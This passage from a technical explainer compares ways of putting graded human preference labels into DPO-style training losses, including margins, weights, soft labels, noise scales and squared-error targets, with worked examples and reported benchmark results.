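exp(g) = (1 + exp(s − m)) / (1 + exp(−s − m))

When m = 0, the right-hand side is exp(s), so s = g. When g = m = 1, s is about 1.65, well above the true gap of 1.

The margin strengthens the push in both directions, but not equally. When s is positive, each of B's wins already produces a push close to the maximum of 1, so the margin can't add much to it and adds more to the push from A's wins. The table shows where the two pushes balance.

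| True gap g | Fitted gap with m = 1 | Fitted gap with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.96 | 5.95 |

A large margin exaggerates small gaps the most. With m = 3, if people choose A over B 62% of the time (g = 0.5), training produces about the same policy as standard DPO would learn from a 93% win rate.

A developer might instead base the margin on a fixed difference between the scores of A and B. If A scores higher by m, the margin is m when an annotator picks A and −m when an annotator picks B. Both terms of the average loss then contain s − m, and the minimum is at s = g + m. If the scores are accurate, m equals g and the fitted gap is twice the true one, because the difference in quality enters the loss through both the win rate and the margin.

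In both versions, the policy moves further than the true reward warrants. With β = 0.1 and g = 1, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 10 under the best policy for the true reward. If the margin equals 1 and applies to either winner, the difference is about 16.5, which makes the odds of A over B about 650 times too high. If the margin changes sign with the winner, the difference is 20, and the odds are about 22,000 times too high.

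A weight leaves the fitted gap alone if it is the same whichever response wins. If it depends on the grade, the fitted gap becomes

s = g + log(average weight when A wins / average weight when B wins)

For example, if A's wins have an average weight of 2 and B's rare wins have an average weight of 1, the fitted gap is 0.69 too large. This error doubles the implied odds that A wins, a much milder distortion than a margin of 3 can cause.

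One could defend these distortions with Whitfill and Slocum's argument. If win rates understate how much some improvements matter, a developer may want larger gaps than Bradley-Terry implies for the pairs with high grades. But margins of 1, 2 and 3 would produce the right gaps only if someone had measured how much more those pairs matter.

The calculation also assumes that each pair has many labels and that training reaches the minimum, but real runs usually stop early. In one of Khorasani and colleagues' preliminary experiments, most pairs had gaps smaller than their margins during training. In such a run, the margin mainly keeps the gradient strong.

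### Learning margins by comparing preferences

Chittepu and colleagues use their comparisons of preferences to set the size of each margin, so developers don't have to choose it. They call the method DPO-PoP, for "preferences over preferences".

Suppose that a labeler considers the preference for A over B stronger than the preference for C over D. The true reward gap between A and B should then be larger than the gap between C and D, so the second gap can serve as a margin for the first:

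loss = −log σ(s_strong − s_weak)

Here s_strong and s_weak are the policy's implicit reward gaps for the stronger and weaker preference. Training could reduce this loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make s_weak negative. To prevent this, the method treats s_weak as a constant when it computes the gradient. It also limits the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculates it with a slowly updated average of the policy's parameters, because the margin would otherwise change too fast and could make the loss explode.

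The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so all the margins begin at 0 and the first step is the same as in standard DPO. The margins then grow as the policy learns the weaker preferences. The judgements determine only the order of the gaps, so the sizes of the gaps depend on the length of training and the upper limit.

The researchers built each judgement by comparing two preferences whose UltraFeedback score gaps differed by at least 1. In one version, which they call iterative sampling, they compared each preference with the same number of weaker ones. In the other, they drew pairs of preferences at random. A preference produces a gradient only when it is the stronger of the two, so random sampling trains more often on strong preferences and therefore combines a margin with something like a weight.

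The table compares these versions with other losses on Llama 3.2 3B. UltraRM, a reward model, compared each model's responses with those of standard DPO. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a language model compares responses to general instructions with reference responses. The results here are corrected for length.

| Loss | Win rate against DPO (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | – | 12.7% |
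| Margin of 1 for every pair | 55% | 12.1% |
| Score gap as margin | 63% | 11.9% |
| Score gap as weight | 54% | 11.4% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 57% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 64% | 14.7% |

The score gap works better as a margin than as a weight, whereas HelpSteer2-Preference found the reverse for reward models. But the margin's advantage over standard DPO appears only when UltraRM is the judge. UltraRM comes from the creators of UltraFeedback, whose scores supplied the margins, so it may favour the same qualities as those scores. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score margin won 59% of UltraRM's comparisons and scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval (11.2% against 10.4%).

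DPO-PoP with random sampling did best on both measures, but it also trained for about twice as many steps as the other methods. Every method made one pass through its data, and DPO-PoP's dataset contained 120,000 comparisons of preferences, twice the number of original pairs.

In a smaller experiment with 7,500 original pairs, DPO-PoP with random sampling had a 57% win rate against standard DPO when it also used 7,500 comparisons, below the 60% for score margins. Its win rate rose to 71% with 15,000 comparisons and 77% with 30,000. The other methods didn't get additional training steps, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the learned margins.

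At equal dataset size, the clearest benefit is in predicting how strong a preference is. With 7,500 comparisons, the gaps learned by random sampling correlated only weakly with UltraFeedback's score gaps on new pairs (rank correlation 0.26), but the correlations were even weaker for score margins (0.21) and standard DPO (0.17).

A loss that ranks more pairs correctly doesn't necessarily train a model to generate better responses. Iterative sampling was better at identifying preferred responses but generated worse ones. In the full 3B experiment, it identified the preferred response in 79% of test pairs, compared with 71% for most other methods. The gain came from pairs with small score gaps, and it was less accurate on pairs with large ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences.

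### Margins on noisy prompts

A margin of k also means the same thing for every prompt, even if annotators judge some prompts much more erratically than others. Khorasani and colleagues combine the margin with a prompt-specific scale q, modelled on the noise scale in their version of Bradley-Terry. They try two ways of doing this, with the following quantities inside −log σ:

- advantage-only: s/q − k
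- whole-residual: (s − k)/q

The table applies both to the running example, with k = 1. The target gap is the value of s at which the quantity inside −log σ becomes positive.

| Scale q | Target gap, advantage-only | Loss, advantage-only | Target gap, whole-residual | Loss, whole-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.137 | 1 | 0.826 |

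In the advantage-only version, the margin is in units of noise, so the same grade requires a larger reward gap on a noisier prompt. In the whole-residual version, the margin is in units of reward, so the target gap stays the same, but the loss is less sensitive to missing it when q is large.

Whether grades should be used as margins or weights depends on what annotators mean by them. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong grades from some annotators predicted that another annotator would pick the same winner. When the others agreed on a winner, the remaining annotator also picked it 96.4% of the time if the others' grades were weak, and 100% of the time if their average grade was above 1.5.

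The 100% figure may be a product of filtering. If HelpSteer3-Preference, like HelpSteer2-Preference, discards pairs whose grades spread over more than two points, any pair where an annotator disagreed with such strong grades would have been removed. Even without this problem, the test couldn't distinguish a large reward gap from a gap that is large relative to the noise, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge.

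### When margins can reveal the noise

Labels that record only which response won are enough to estimate the ratio of a prompt's reward gaps to its noise scale, but not the gaps or the scale separately. Known margins are fixed amounts of reward, so in the whole-residual version they can sometimes make it possible to estimate each one.

Suppose that a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each with a margin of 1. Write t for the value of (reward gap − margin)/q in each comparison. The reward gap between a and c must equal the other two gaps added together, so the gaps cancel in the following sum:

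t_ab + t_bc − t_ac = −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and q is 2, the three values of t are 0, 0 and 0.5. The sum is −0.5, which gives q = 2.

If the margin between a and c were 2 instead, the margins would cancel too, and the sum would be 0 for every q. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with q = 1 would then give the same values of t as rewards of 6, 3 and 0 with q = 2. Khorasani and colleagues' identification theorem shows more generally that the values of t determine q, and therefore the noise scale, as well as all the reward gaps, unless each response can be given a number so that every margin is the difference between the two responses' numbers. When the margin between a and c is 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 meet this condition.

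The theorem hardly applies to the available data. Most prompts have only one pair of responses. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, the theorem's condition holds for none of the prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3-Preference. The theorem also assumes that the values of t are known, but a dataset contains only winners and grades.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate q by pooling prompts. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies with fixed margins, each on four of the groups. They use each policy to calculate implicit reward gaps for the group left out of its training. They then train a small network, using the whole-residual loss on these gaps, to predict q from a numerical summary of the prompt. Its output stays between 0.5 and 2 and has a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. They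 freeze this network before training the final policy.

The fitted q may not measure noise. A smaller q reduces the loss when an auxiliary policy's gap is larger than the margin, and a larger q reduces it when the gap is smaller. In the preliminary experiment where most gaps fell short of their margins, the researchers trained q and the policy together without fixing the average of q. Nearly every prompt ended up with a q close to the upper limit of 2, because raising q was an easy way to reduce the loss.

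They also tried training the network directly on how much annotators' grades varied. Its predictions for new prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation, but the policy trained with them still won 56% of comparisons against DPO on a panel of 400 prompts and 54% on a panel of 800. A prompt scale can apparently help for reasons largely unrelated to annotators' disagreement.

### Separating margins from length normalisation

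Khorasani and colleagues' best method adds length normalisation to the whole-residual loss. It divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before calculating the gap. Without this step, small changes in each token's probability can add up to a large gap for a long response. To keep the gaps at a similar size after this division, the researchers multiply β by the typical response length in the data, which raises it from 0.05 to about 18.

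The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. A Skywork reward model compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of standard DPO. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, again with a correction for length. SimPO is an existing method that normalises for length and uses the same margin for every pair, without grades or a reference policy.

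| Loss | Graded margin | Length normalisation | Learned q | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | No | No | No | – | 16.4% |
| Fixed graded margin | Yes | No | No | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Whole-residual | Yes | No | Yes | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Length-normalised, q = 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Length-normalised, learned q | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65.3% | 21.6% |
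| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 58.9% | 15.3% |

The margin alone contributes little to the final result. It won 54.8% of comparisons with DPO but scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval. Margins of 0.75k, which Khorasani and colleagues use as their version of ODPO, won 52.8% of comparisons and scored 17.3% on AlpacaEval. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the first set of margins won 50.6% and the 0.75k margins won 51.4%. On HelpSteer2-Preference, they won 52.2% and 49.3%, respectively. Of these six win rates, only the 54.8% has a confidence interval that excludes 50%.

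Adding length normalisation to the fixed margin raised the win rate by less than two points, well within the uncertainty. The win rate improved much more when the researchers also learned q. In a direct comparison of the two length-normalised policies, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time (confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Without length normalisation, a learned scale added only one point to the fixed margin, but the scale in that run came from auxiliary policies with 1 billion parameters, so the two additions aren't directly comparable.

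No run used both length normalisation and a learned scale without also using a graded margin. SimPO is the closest test of length normalisation without grades. It beat the length-normalised loss with q = 1 on the 800 prompts but scored lower on AlpacaEval, and unlike that loss, it has no reference policy. It is therefore unclear whether the best method depends on the grades or would work nearly as well without them.

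The best method also used far more computation. Its five auxiliary policies took 1,133 updates in total, while the final policy and the DPO model each took 150. The main results come from a single random seed, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs.

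## Grades as probabilities

With a margin or a weight, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so even a pair marked "slightly better" never stops pushing the policy. A soft label gives each grade a gap at which the push ends. The developer turns the grade into a target probability p that the preferred response is better, and trains the policy to predict p instead of a certain win. The loss is the cross-entropy between p and the policy's own prediction, σ(s):

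loss = −p × log σ(s) − (1 − p) × log σ(−s)

The first part is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled, and the second is the DPO loss with the responses swapped. When p = 1, the second part is zero and the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

The derivative of the first part with respect to s is −p(1 − σ(s)), and that of the second is (1 − p)σ(s). They add up to σ(s) − p, which is zero when σ(s) = p. The minimum is therefore at

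s = log( p / (1 − p) )

and the gradient weight is p − σ(s). The table uses probabilities of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 for the three grades and applies the loss to the running example, where s = 0.5.

| Label | p | Target gap | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win only (standard DPO) | 1 | infinite | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Slightly better (k = 1) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.649 | 0.028 |
| Better (k = 2) | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.574 | 0.178 |
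| Significantly better (k = 3) | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.499 | 0.328 |

If the label is "slightly better", training on this pair is nearly finished. The loss is 0.649, just above its minimum of 0.647, which is not zero because the label leaves the outcome uncertain. If s rose to 2, the gradient weight would be −0.231, and training would narrow the margin between the two responses.

At the start of training, when s = 0, the gradient weights are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3. The first step therefore differs only in size from the step produced by multiplying the loss by the grade. The two methods diverge later, as each pair approaches its target.

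Someone still has to choose the probabilities. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the use of soft labels for grades to Gunter and colleagues, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for a four-step scale. They object that margins are arbitrary, and the same is true of these probabilities. The choice matters most when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the target from 2.94 to 4.60, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.69 moves it only from 0.62 to 0.80. To choose well, a developer needs to know what p represents, which could be the chance that the label is correct or the share of people who would agree with it.

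### The chance that a label is wrong

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses p to allow for mislabelled pairs. If annotators record the wrong winner in a fraction ε of pairs, the method sets p = 1 − ε for every pair, whatever its grade. With ε = 0.1, the target gap is 2.20.

This keeps the gap finite when a pair has only one label, but with many labels it corrects in the wrong direction. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, but 10% of labels are reversed, so A wins only 82% of the recorded comparisons. Conservative DPO assigns A a target of 0.9 when it wins and 0.1 when it loses. The average target is 0.756, which is even further below the true 90% than the recorded 82%.

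A later method, robust DPO, removes this bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient weights of both methods. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from the standard DPO weight, while robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.278 for conservative DPO and 0.503 for robust DPO. On average over many labels, robust DPO recovers the true 90%. But its weight never falls below 0.125 here, so a pair with a single label has no finite target.

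Xu and colleagues put the error into the model of the label instead:

loss = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(s) + εσ(−s) ]

This also recovers the 90%, and its weight in the running example is 0.314. ε can vary between pairs, because annotators are more likely to mislabel some pairs than others. A small logistic model estimates ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect on training, and a pair with ε above 0.5 trains the policy to favour the response that the annotator rejected.

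The features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the estimate can show that a certain kind of pair is prone to labeling errors, but not that a particular label looks wrong. A grade could help because an annotator who finds one response only slightly better probably came closer to choosing the other.

### A grade as a share of the vote

The other way to read p is as a level of agreement. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) begin *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* with the problem that graded labels go to waste. They report that the Llama 3 team collected labels in four grades, then merged the top two grades and discarded the pairs labeled with the other two. Soft labels would keep all four grades.

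Liu and colleagues give each grade a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for "the same" and 0 for "B is better". They assume that, for every pair, the average of these numbers over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, 60% of annotators could answer "A is better" and 40% "the same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the actual weight.

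The soft-label loss is linear in p, so replacing varying labels with their average doesn't change the expected loss. If the assumption holds, graded and binary labels therefore lead to the same reward gaps with unlimited data. Graded labels have the advantage of being less noisy. In the example, a binary label is 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16, while the three-step labels have a variance of 0.06. On a five-step scale where "slightly better" counts as 0.75, if 80% of annotators chose that grade and 20% chose "better", the variance would be 0.01.

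Liu and colleagues express the benefit through *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. The calculation gives each training example a random plus or minus sign, finds the model in the class with the largest sum of signed losses, and divides that sum by the number of examples. It then averages the result over many draws of signs and datasets. The complexity is high if the class can match its losses to arbitrary signs. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model's loss on new pairs will be close to its training loss.

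Their theorem states that this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. The proof uses a biased coin toss to simulate a binary label from a graded one. A grade of 0.75 becomes a win for A three times in four and a win for B otherwise. The toss preserves the average and adds only noise, which gives the models more to fit. The result also holds for DPO because DPO applies the same loss to implicit rewards.

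The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which could be zero, and it covers only how well a model predicts preferences.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained reward models with 1 and 2 billion parameters on about 80,000 comparisons. They used a much larger reward model to get the true probability for each pair, then drew labels from that probability at several levels of detail. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs. RewardBench's pairs come from different sources than the training data.

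| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five steps | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three steps | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a third option, but on new pairs from the same source as the training data, all label types were within about half a percentage point of each other. Because the researchers generated the labels to satisfy the assumption exactly, the experiment tests what follows from the assumption but not whether real annotators satisfy it.

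They also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Ties have p = 0.5, so they pull the gap towards 0. Changing a quarter of the pairs to ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged. Larger shares gave mixed results, and when every pair was a tie, accuracy was at or below chance. Ties improved the size of the gaps more clearly than they improved accuracy. Gemma's loss against the true probabilities was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with a quarter of them, which suggests that the model trained without ties had become far too confident.

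### When everyone agrees slightly

Real annotators can easily violate the assumption. In the earlier example, the two replies are identical except for a spelling error in one. Every annotator prefers the corrected reply, so its share of the vote is 1. But they all find it only slightly better and record 0.75, so the average grade is 0.75 when the assumption requires 1.

Graded and binary labels now lead to different policies, even with unlimited data. Binary labels push the gap towards infinity, while graded labels stop it at log 3, or about 1.1. A developer may well prefer the smaller gap, because a spelling error matters little. But p then measures importance, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that gap.

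The assumption can also fail when people disagree. If 60% of people find A much better (1) and 40% find B slightly better (0.25), the average grade is 0.70, ten points above A's share of the vote, because the majority has the stronger preference.

Khorasani and colleagues found 96.4% agreement on pairs with weak grades, which suggests that slight but widely shared preferences are common. The figure comes from filtered data, and only from pairs on which the other annotators agreed, but a p of 0.65 or 0.75 would still badly understate agreement on those pairs.

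Liu and colleagues suggest changing the annotation guidelines to say that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This answers the complaint that p is arbitrary, because annotators would see the number when they choose a grade. It also changes their task. Someone who sees the spelling error should now choose the top grade, and someone who personally prefers B but expects most people to prefer A should vote for A. The labels then record predictions about other people's preferences, and the developer no longer learns how much better the response is.

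### From score gaps to probabilities

If each response has a numerical score, a formula can set p. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, proposed, uses the Bradley-Terry curve:

p = σ(γ × m)

Here m is the difference between the two scores and γ is a scale that the developer tunes. With γ = 1, score differences of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

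The logistic function and the log-odds in the target formula cancel, so the target gap is s = γm. MMPO therefore trains the implicit reward gap to be proportional to the score difference, and the probability is an intermediate step. In the running example, a score difference of 3 with γ = 1 sets a target of 3. MMPO stops widening the gap when it reaches 3, whereas a loss with a margin of 3 would only begin to ease its push at that point.

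Kim and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores and, separately, with SHP, a set of Reddit replies scored by net user votes. The table shows results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates a model's answers out of 10.

| Training | UltraFeedback | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (the supervised fine-tuned model) | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO without close pairs, best cut-off | 7.07 | 7.08 |
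| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 | 7.12 | – |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On the Reddit data, DPO made the model worse and MMPO made it better. Much of that difference seems to come from close pairs, since DPO also improved on the starting model once the researchers removed them. On UltraFeedback, removing close pairs hurt performance. Conservative DPO also did worse than DPO there, so soft targets helped only when they varied with the scores.

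The UltraFeedback advantage of 0.13 points is too small to be strong evidence. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of training prompts with three runs each. A reward model's scores separated the two sets clearly, but MT-Bench results varied so much that they showed almost nothing about the difference.

MMPO also made the policy's predicted probabilities more accurate. On human comparisons from older datasets, the average difference between the policy's confidence and its accuracy was 0.097, compared with 0.198 for DPO. The loss trains for this almost directly, so the improvement is less surprising than a gain in response quality.

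### The reward-aware loss of Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same loss while training a 340-billion-parameter model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a reward model had ranked most of the preference pairs, and its scores showed that some rejected responses were almost as good as the preferred ones. DPO kept widening the gap between the two anyway, and the policy "unlearned" good responses.

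The reward-aware loss compares two Bernoulli distributions, which are distributions over two outcomes, like a biased coin. One coin shows a win with probability σ(b), where b is the reward model's gap multiplied by a scale η. The other shows a win with probability σ(s). The loss is the KL divergence between them:

loss = σ(b) × log[ σ(b)/σ(s) ] + (1 − σ(b)) × log[ (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(s)) ]

If p = σ(b), this is the soft-label loss minus its minimum. For "slightly better" in the running example, it is 0.649 − 0.647, or about 0.002. The minimum doesn't depend on the policy, so both losses have the same gradients. The loss is therefore equivalent to MMPO's, except that the scores come from a reward model instead of GPT-4 or Reddit. Sun and colleagues point out that an infinite b gives standard DPO and a constant b gives conservative DPO. They also extend the loss to several responses by matching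 the two sets of probabilities that the rewards imply over the whole group.

NVIDIA first trained the model with DPO on 160,000 examples, then trained it for three rounds with the reward-aware loss on a set of 300,000. Each round started from the previous round's model and used that model as the reference policy.

| Test | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
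| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

The improvement on exact instructions is large, but these figures can't show that the loss caused it. The later rounds also had a larger, more loosely filtered dataset, more training, and a fresh reference policy each time. A fair comparison would have been to continue with DPO on the same 300,000 examples.

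Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, later designed a cleaner way to compare losses. They treated a reward model as ground truth, used it to label responses to 120,000 prompts, and then scored the trained policies with the same model. A loss can then do well only by teaching the policy the reward model's preferences. They report that a version of the reward-aware loss that uses fresh samples from the policy outperformed existing methods.

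### Geometric averaging

The soft-label loss has also done much worse than standard DPO, in experiments from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The method in that paper leaves the DPO loss in place but blurs the two responses together. It replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average,

π(y_w | x)^p × π(y_l | x)^(1 − p)

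and the probability of the rejected response with the same expression with the weights exchanged. It does this for both the policy and the reference policy. In the logarithm, the preferred side has p parts of one implicit reward and 1 − p of the other, and the rejected side has the reverse. Subtracting leaves the original gap multiplied by 2p − 1:

loss = −log σ( (2p − 1) × s )

(The averages should also be normalised to sum to 1, but the method treats the normalising terms as constants and ignores them.)

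This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2p − 1), so a weak preference counts as a noisy judgement. The loss has no finite target when p is above 0.5, and the pair has no effect when p is exactly 0.5. The table compares the gradient weights of this loss with those of the soft-label loss.

| Label | Both losses, s = 0 | Soft label, s = 0.5 | Geometric, s = 0.5 | Soft label, s = 5 | Geometric, s = 5 |
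|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (p = 0.65) | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.139 | −0.343 | 0.055 |
| Better (p = 0.80) | 0.30 | 0.178 | 0.255 | −0.193 | 0.028 |
| Significantly better (p = 0.95) | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.350 | −0.043 | 0.010 |

The two losses start out identical. By s = 5, the soft-label loss is narrowing the gap between the responses in every pair, while geometric averaging is still widening it, most strongly for the weakest preference.

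The researchers trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS. They took p from the probability that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to each response being preferable. In existing datasets, p was nearly always above 0.95, so they built new pairs with p closer to 0.5, including plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, so the tests favour policies whose responses match its preferences. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat GPT-4's.

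| Loss | Plans | Plans, only pairs with p below 0.8 | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 66.2% | 67.6% | 16.2% |
| Soft label | 35.7% | 44.6% | 16.1% |
| Geometric averaging | 72.4% | 72.4% | 19.8% |

On average, the soft-label policy was the best at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% on pairs that included a plan by GPT-4.

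A toy problem with 100 possible actions offers an explanation. The training data had two peaks, one of them at low rewards. The policy trained with the soft-label loss learned the preferences accurately, but its most probable action was still in the low-reward peak. A model that always chooses its most probable output would therefore get a low reward. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to high-reward actions.

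But the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so if β is large, a common but mediocre action can remain the most probable even when the rewards are accurate. Larger reward gaps have the same effect on the policy as a smaller β. The soft-label loss may therefore have performed worse because its β was too high for its modest targets. Kim and colleagues adjusted the size of all their targets through γ, whereas these experiments used PaLM 2-L's probabilities unchanged. The published comparison of β values covers only DPO, which did best at 0.1, and geometric averaging, which did best at 0.3.

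## Grades as numerical ratings

MMPO trains the implicit reward gap to be proportional to the difference in scores, but first converts that difference into a probability. A developer who trusts the scores can skip the conversion, treat the score gap as a measurement of the reward gap, and penalise the squared difference between the two. The squared loss first appeared in a method that uses no ratings and gives every pair the same target.

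### One target for every pair

IPO, short for identity preference optimization, is the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed for DPO's unlimited gaps. Apart from a constant factor, its loss for a pair is

loss = (s − ½)²

The ½ comes from IPO's objective. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward replaced by a win probability, the chance that people prefer the response to one drawn from the reference policy. The best policy has the same form as before, so the implicit reward gap between two responses should equal the difference between their win probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

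A single label shows only which response won, so the derivation uses each pair in both orders. The gap is s with a target of 1 when the winner comes first, and −s with a target of 0 when the loser comes first. The total squared error is (s − 1)² + s², which is lowest at s = ½.

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, IPO fits a gap between −½ and ½. If a share p of them prefer response A to the only alternative, the fitted gap in A's favor is p − ½. A 73% win rate gives a gap of 0.23, compared with 1 under DPO. A unanimous vote gives a gap of 0.5, whereas DPO's would be infinite.

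The pair in the running example has s = 0.5, which is IPO's target, so its loss is zero whether the annotator marked the preferred response as slightly or significantly better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target amplifies the training signal on pairs whose true gap is below 0.5 and dampens it on pairs with a larger true gap.

The target is also relative to the reference policy, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the preferred response. At β = 0.1, a gap of ½ means the two log-ratios differ by 5. If the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 8 higher than that of the preferred response, it is still 3 higher when the loss reaches zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for any pair where the reference policy's error is larger than the target.

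### A separate target for each pair

Write d for the rating gap. Replacing IPO's ½ with d gives

loss = (s − d)²

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train policies with this loss in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, and it is called Distilled DPO in later work. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here, the differences between the policy's implicit rewards are trained to match the differences between the rewards from an explicit reward model, which was fitted to human comparisons.

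The derivative with respect to s is 2(s − d), so the loss is lowest at s = d. The table shows the loss for the running example and includes MMPO at γ = 1 for comparison because both have the same targets.

| Label | Target gap | Squared loss | Gradient weight, squared loss | Gradient weight, MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, any grade | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rating gap of 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.109 |
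| Rating gap of 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.258 |
| Rating gap of 3 | 3 | 6.25 | 5 | 0.330 |

Under the squared loss, a pair's gradient weight grows without limit as the pair gets further from its target, while under MMPO it never exceeds 1. A pair that a careless rater scored 10 points apart would have a weight of 19 under the squared loss. This may be why Viano and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value to get good results from Distilled DPO.

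The two losses also average noisy ratings differently. If one rater puts the gap at 0 and another at 4, the squared loss is lowest at their mean, 2. MMPO averages the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, so its loss is lowest at 1.05. Random errors in the ratings therefore cancel under the squared loss if they average zero.

### Ratings on the wrong scale

One point on a rating scale may not equal one unit of reward. If every rating gap is c times the true reward gap, the policy learns gaps that are c times too large. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref × exp(c × r/β), which is what RLHF would produce with the true reward r and a KL coefficient of β/c. For example, rating gaps that are three times too large have the same effect as dividing β by three, so a developer can compensate by tripling β.

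Rating scales can differ greatly. At β = 0.1, a gap of 3 points on a ten-point scale requires the log-ratios to differ by 30. In experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, the reward model ArmoRM gave responses average scores of only about 0.12 to 0.20. A gap of 0.05 on that scale requires the log-ratios to differ by 0.5.

Changing β can't help if the error in the rating gap varies between pairs. For example, if a rater uses the whole scale for chat but gives nearly all programs a 3 or a 4, the policy learns too little from the programs. Changing β also can't help if the step from 1 to 2 represents a bigger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5. Adding a constant to both ratings does no harm, because it doesn't change the gap between them.

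### Adding the rating to the reward

Distilled DPO doesn't use the winner label at all. Viano and colleagues propose two ways of combining it with the rating gap. Their first method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), starts from an RLHF objective with two rewards, the unknown reward r behind people's choices and the recorded rating r̂:

average of [ r + (β/β₁) × r̂ ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β₁ expresses distrust of the ratings, so a small β₁ gives them more influence. The best policy is

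π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r/β + r̂/β₁ ) / Z(x)

Solving for r gives the implicit reward, plus the usual prompt term, minus (β/β₁) × r̂. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the prompt term and leaves

loss = −log σ( s − (β/β₁) × d )

This is a margin loss whose margin is proportional to the rating gap. When β₁ = β, the margin equals the rating gap, so a gap of 3 in the running example gives the same loss of 2.579 as a margin of 3 did.

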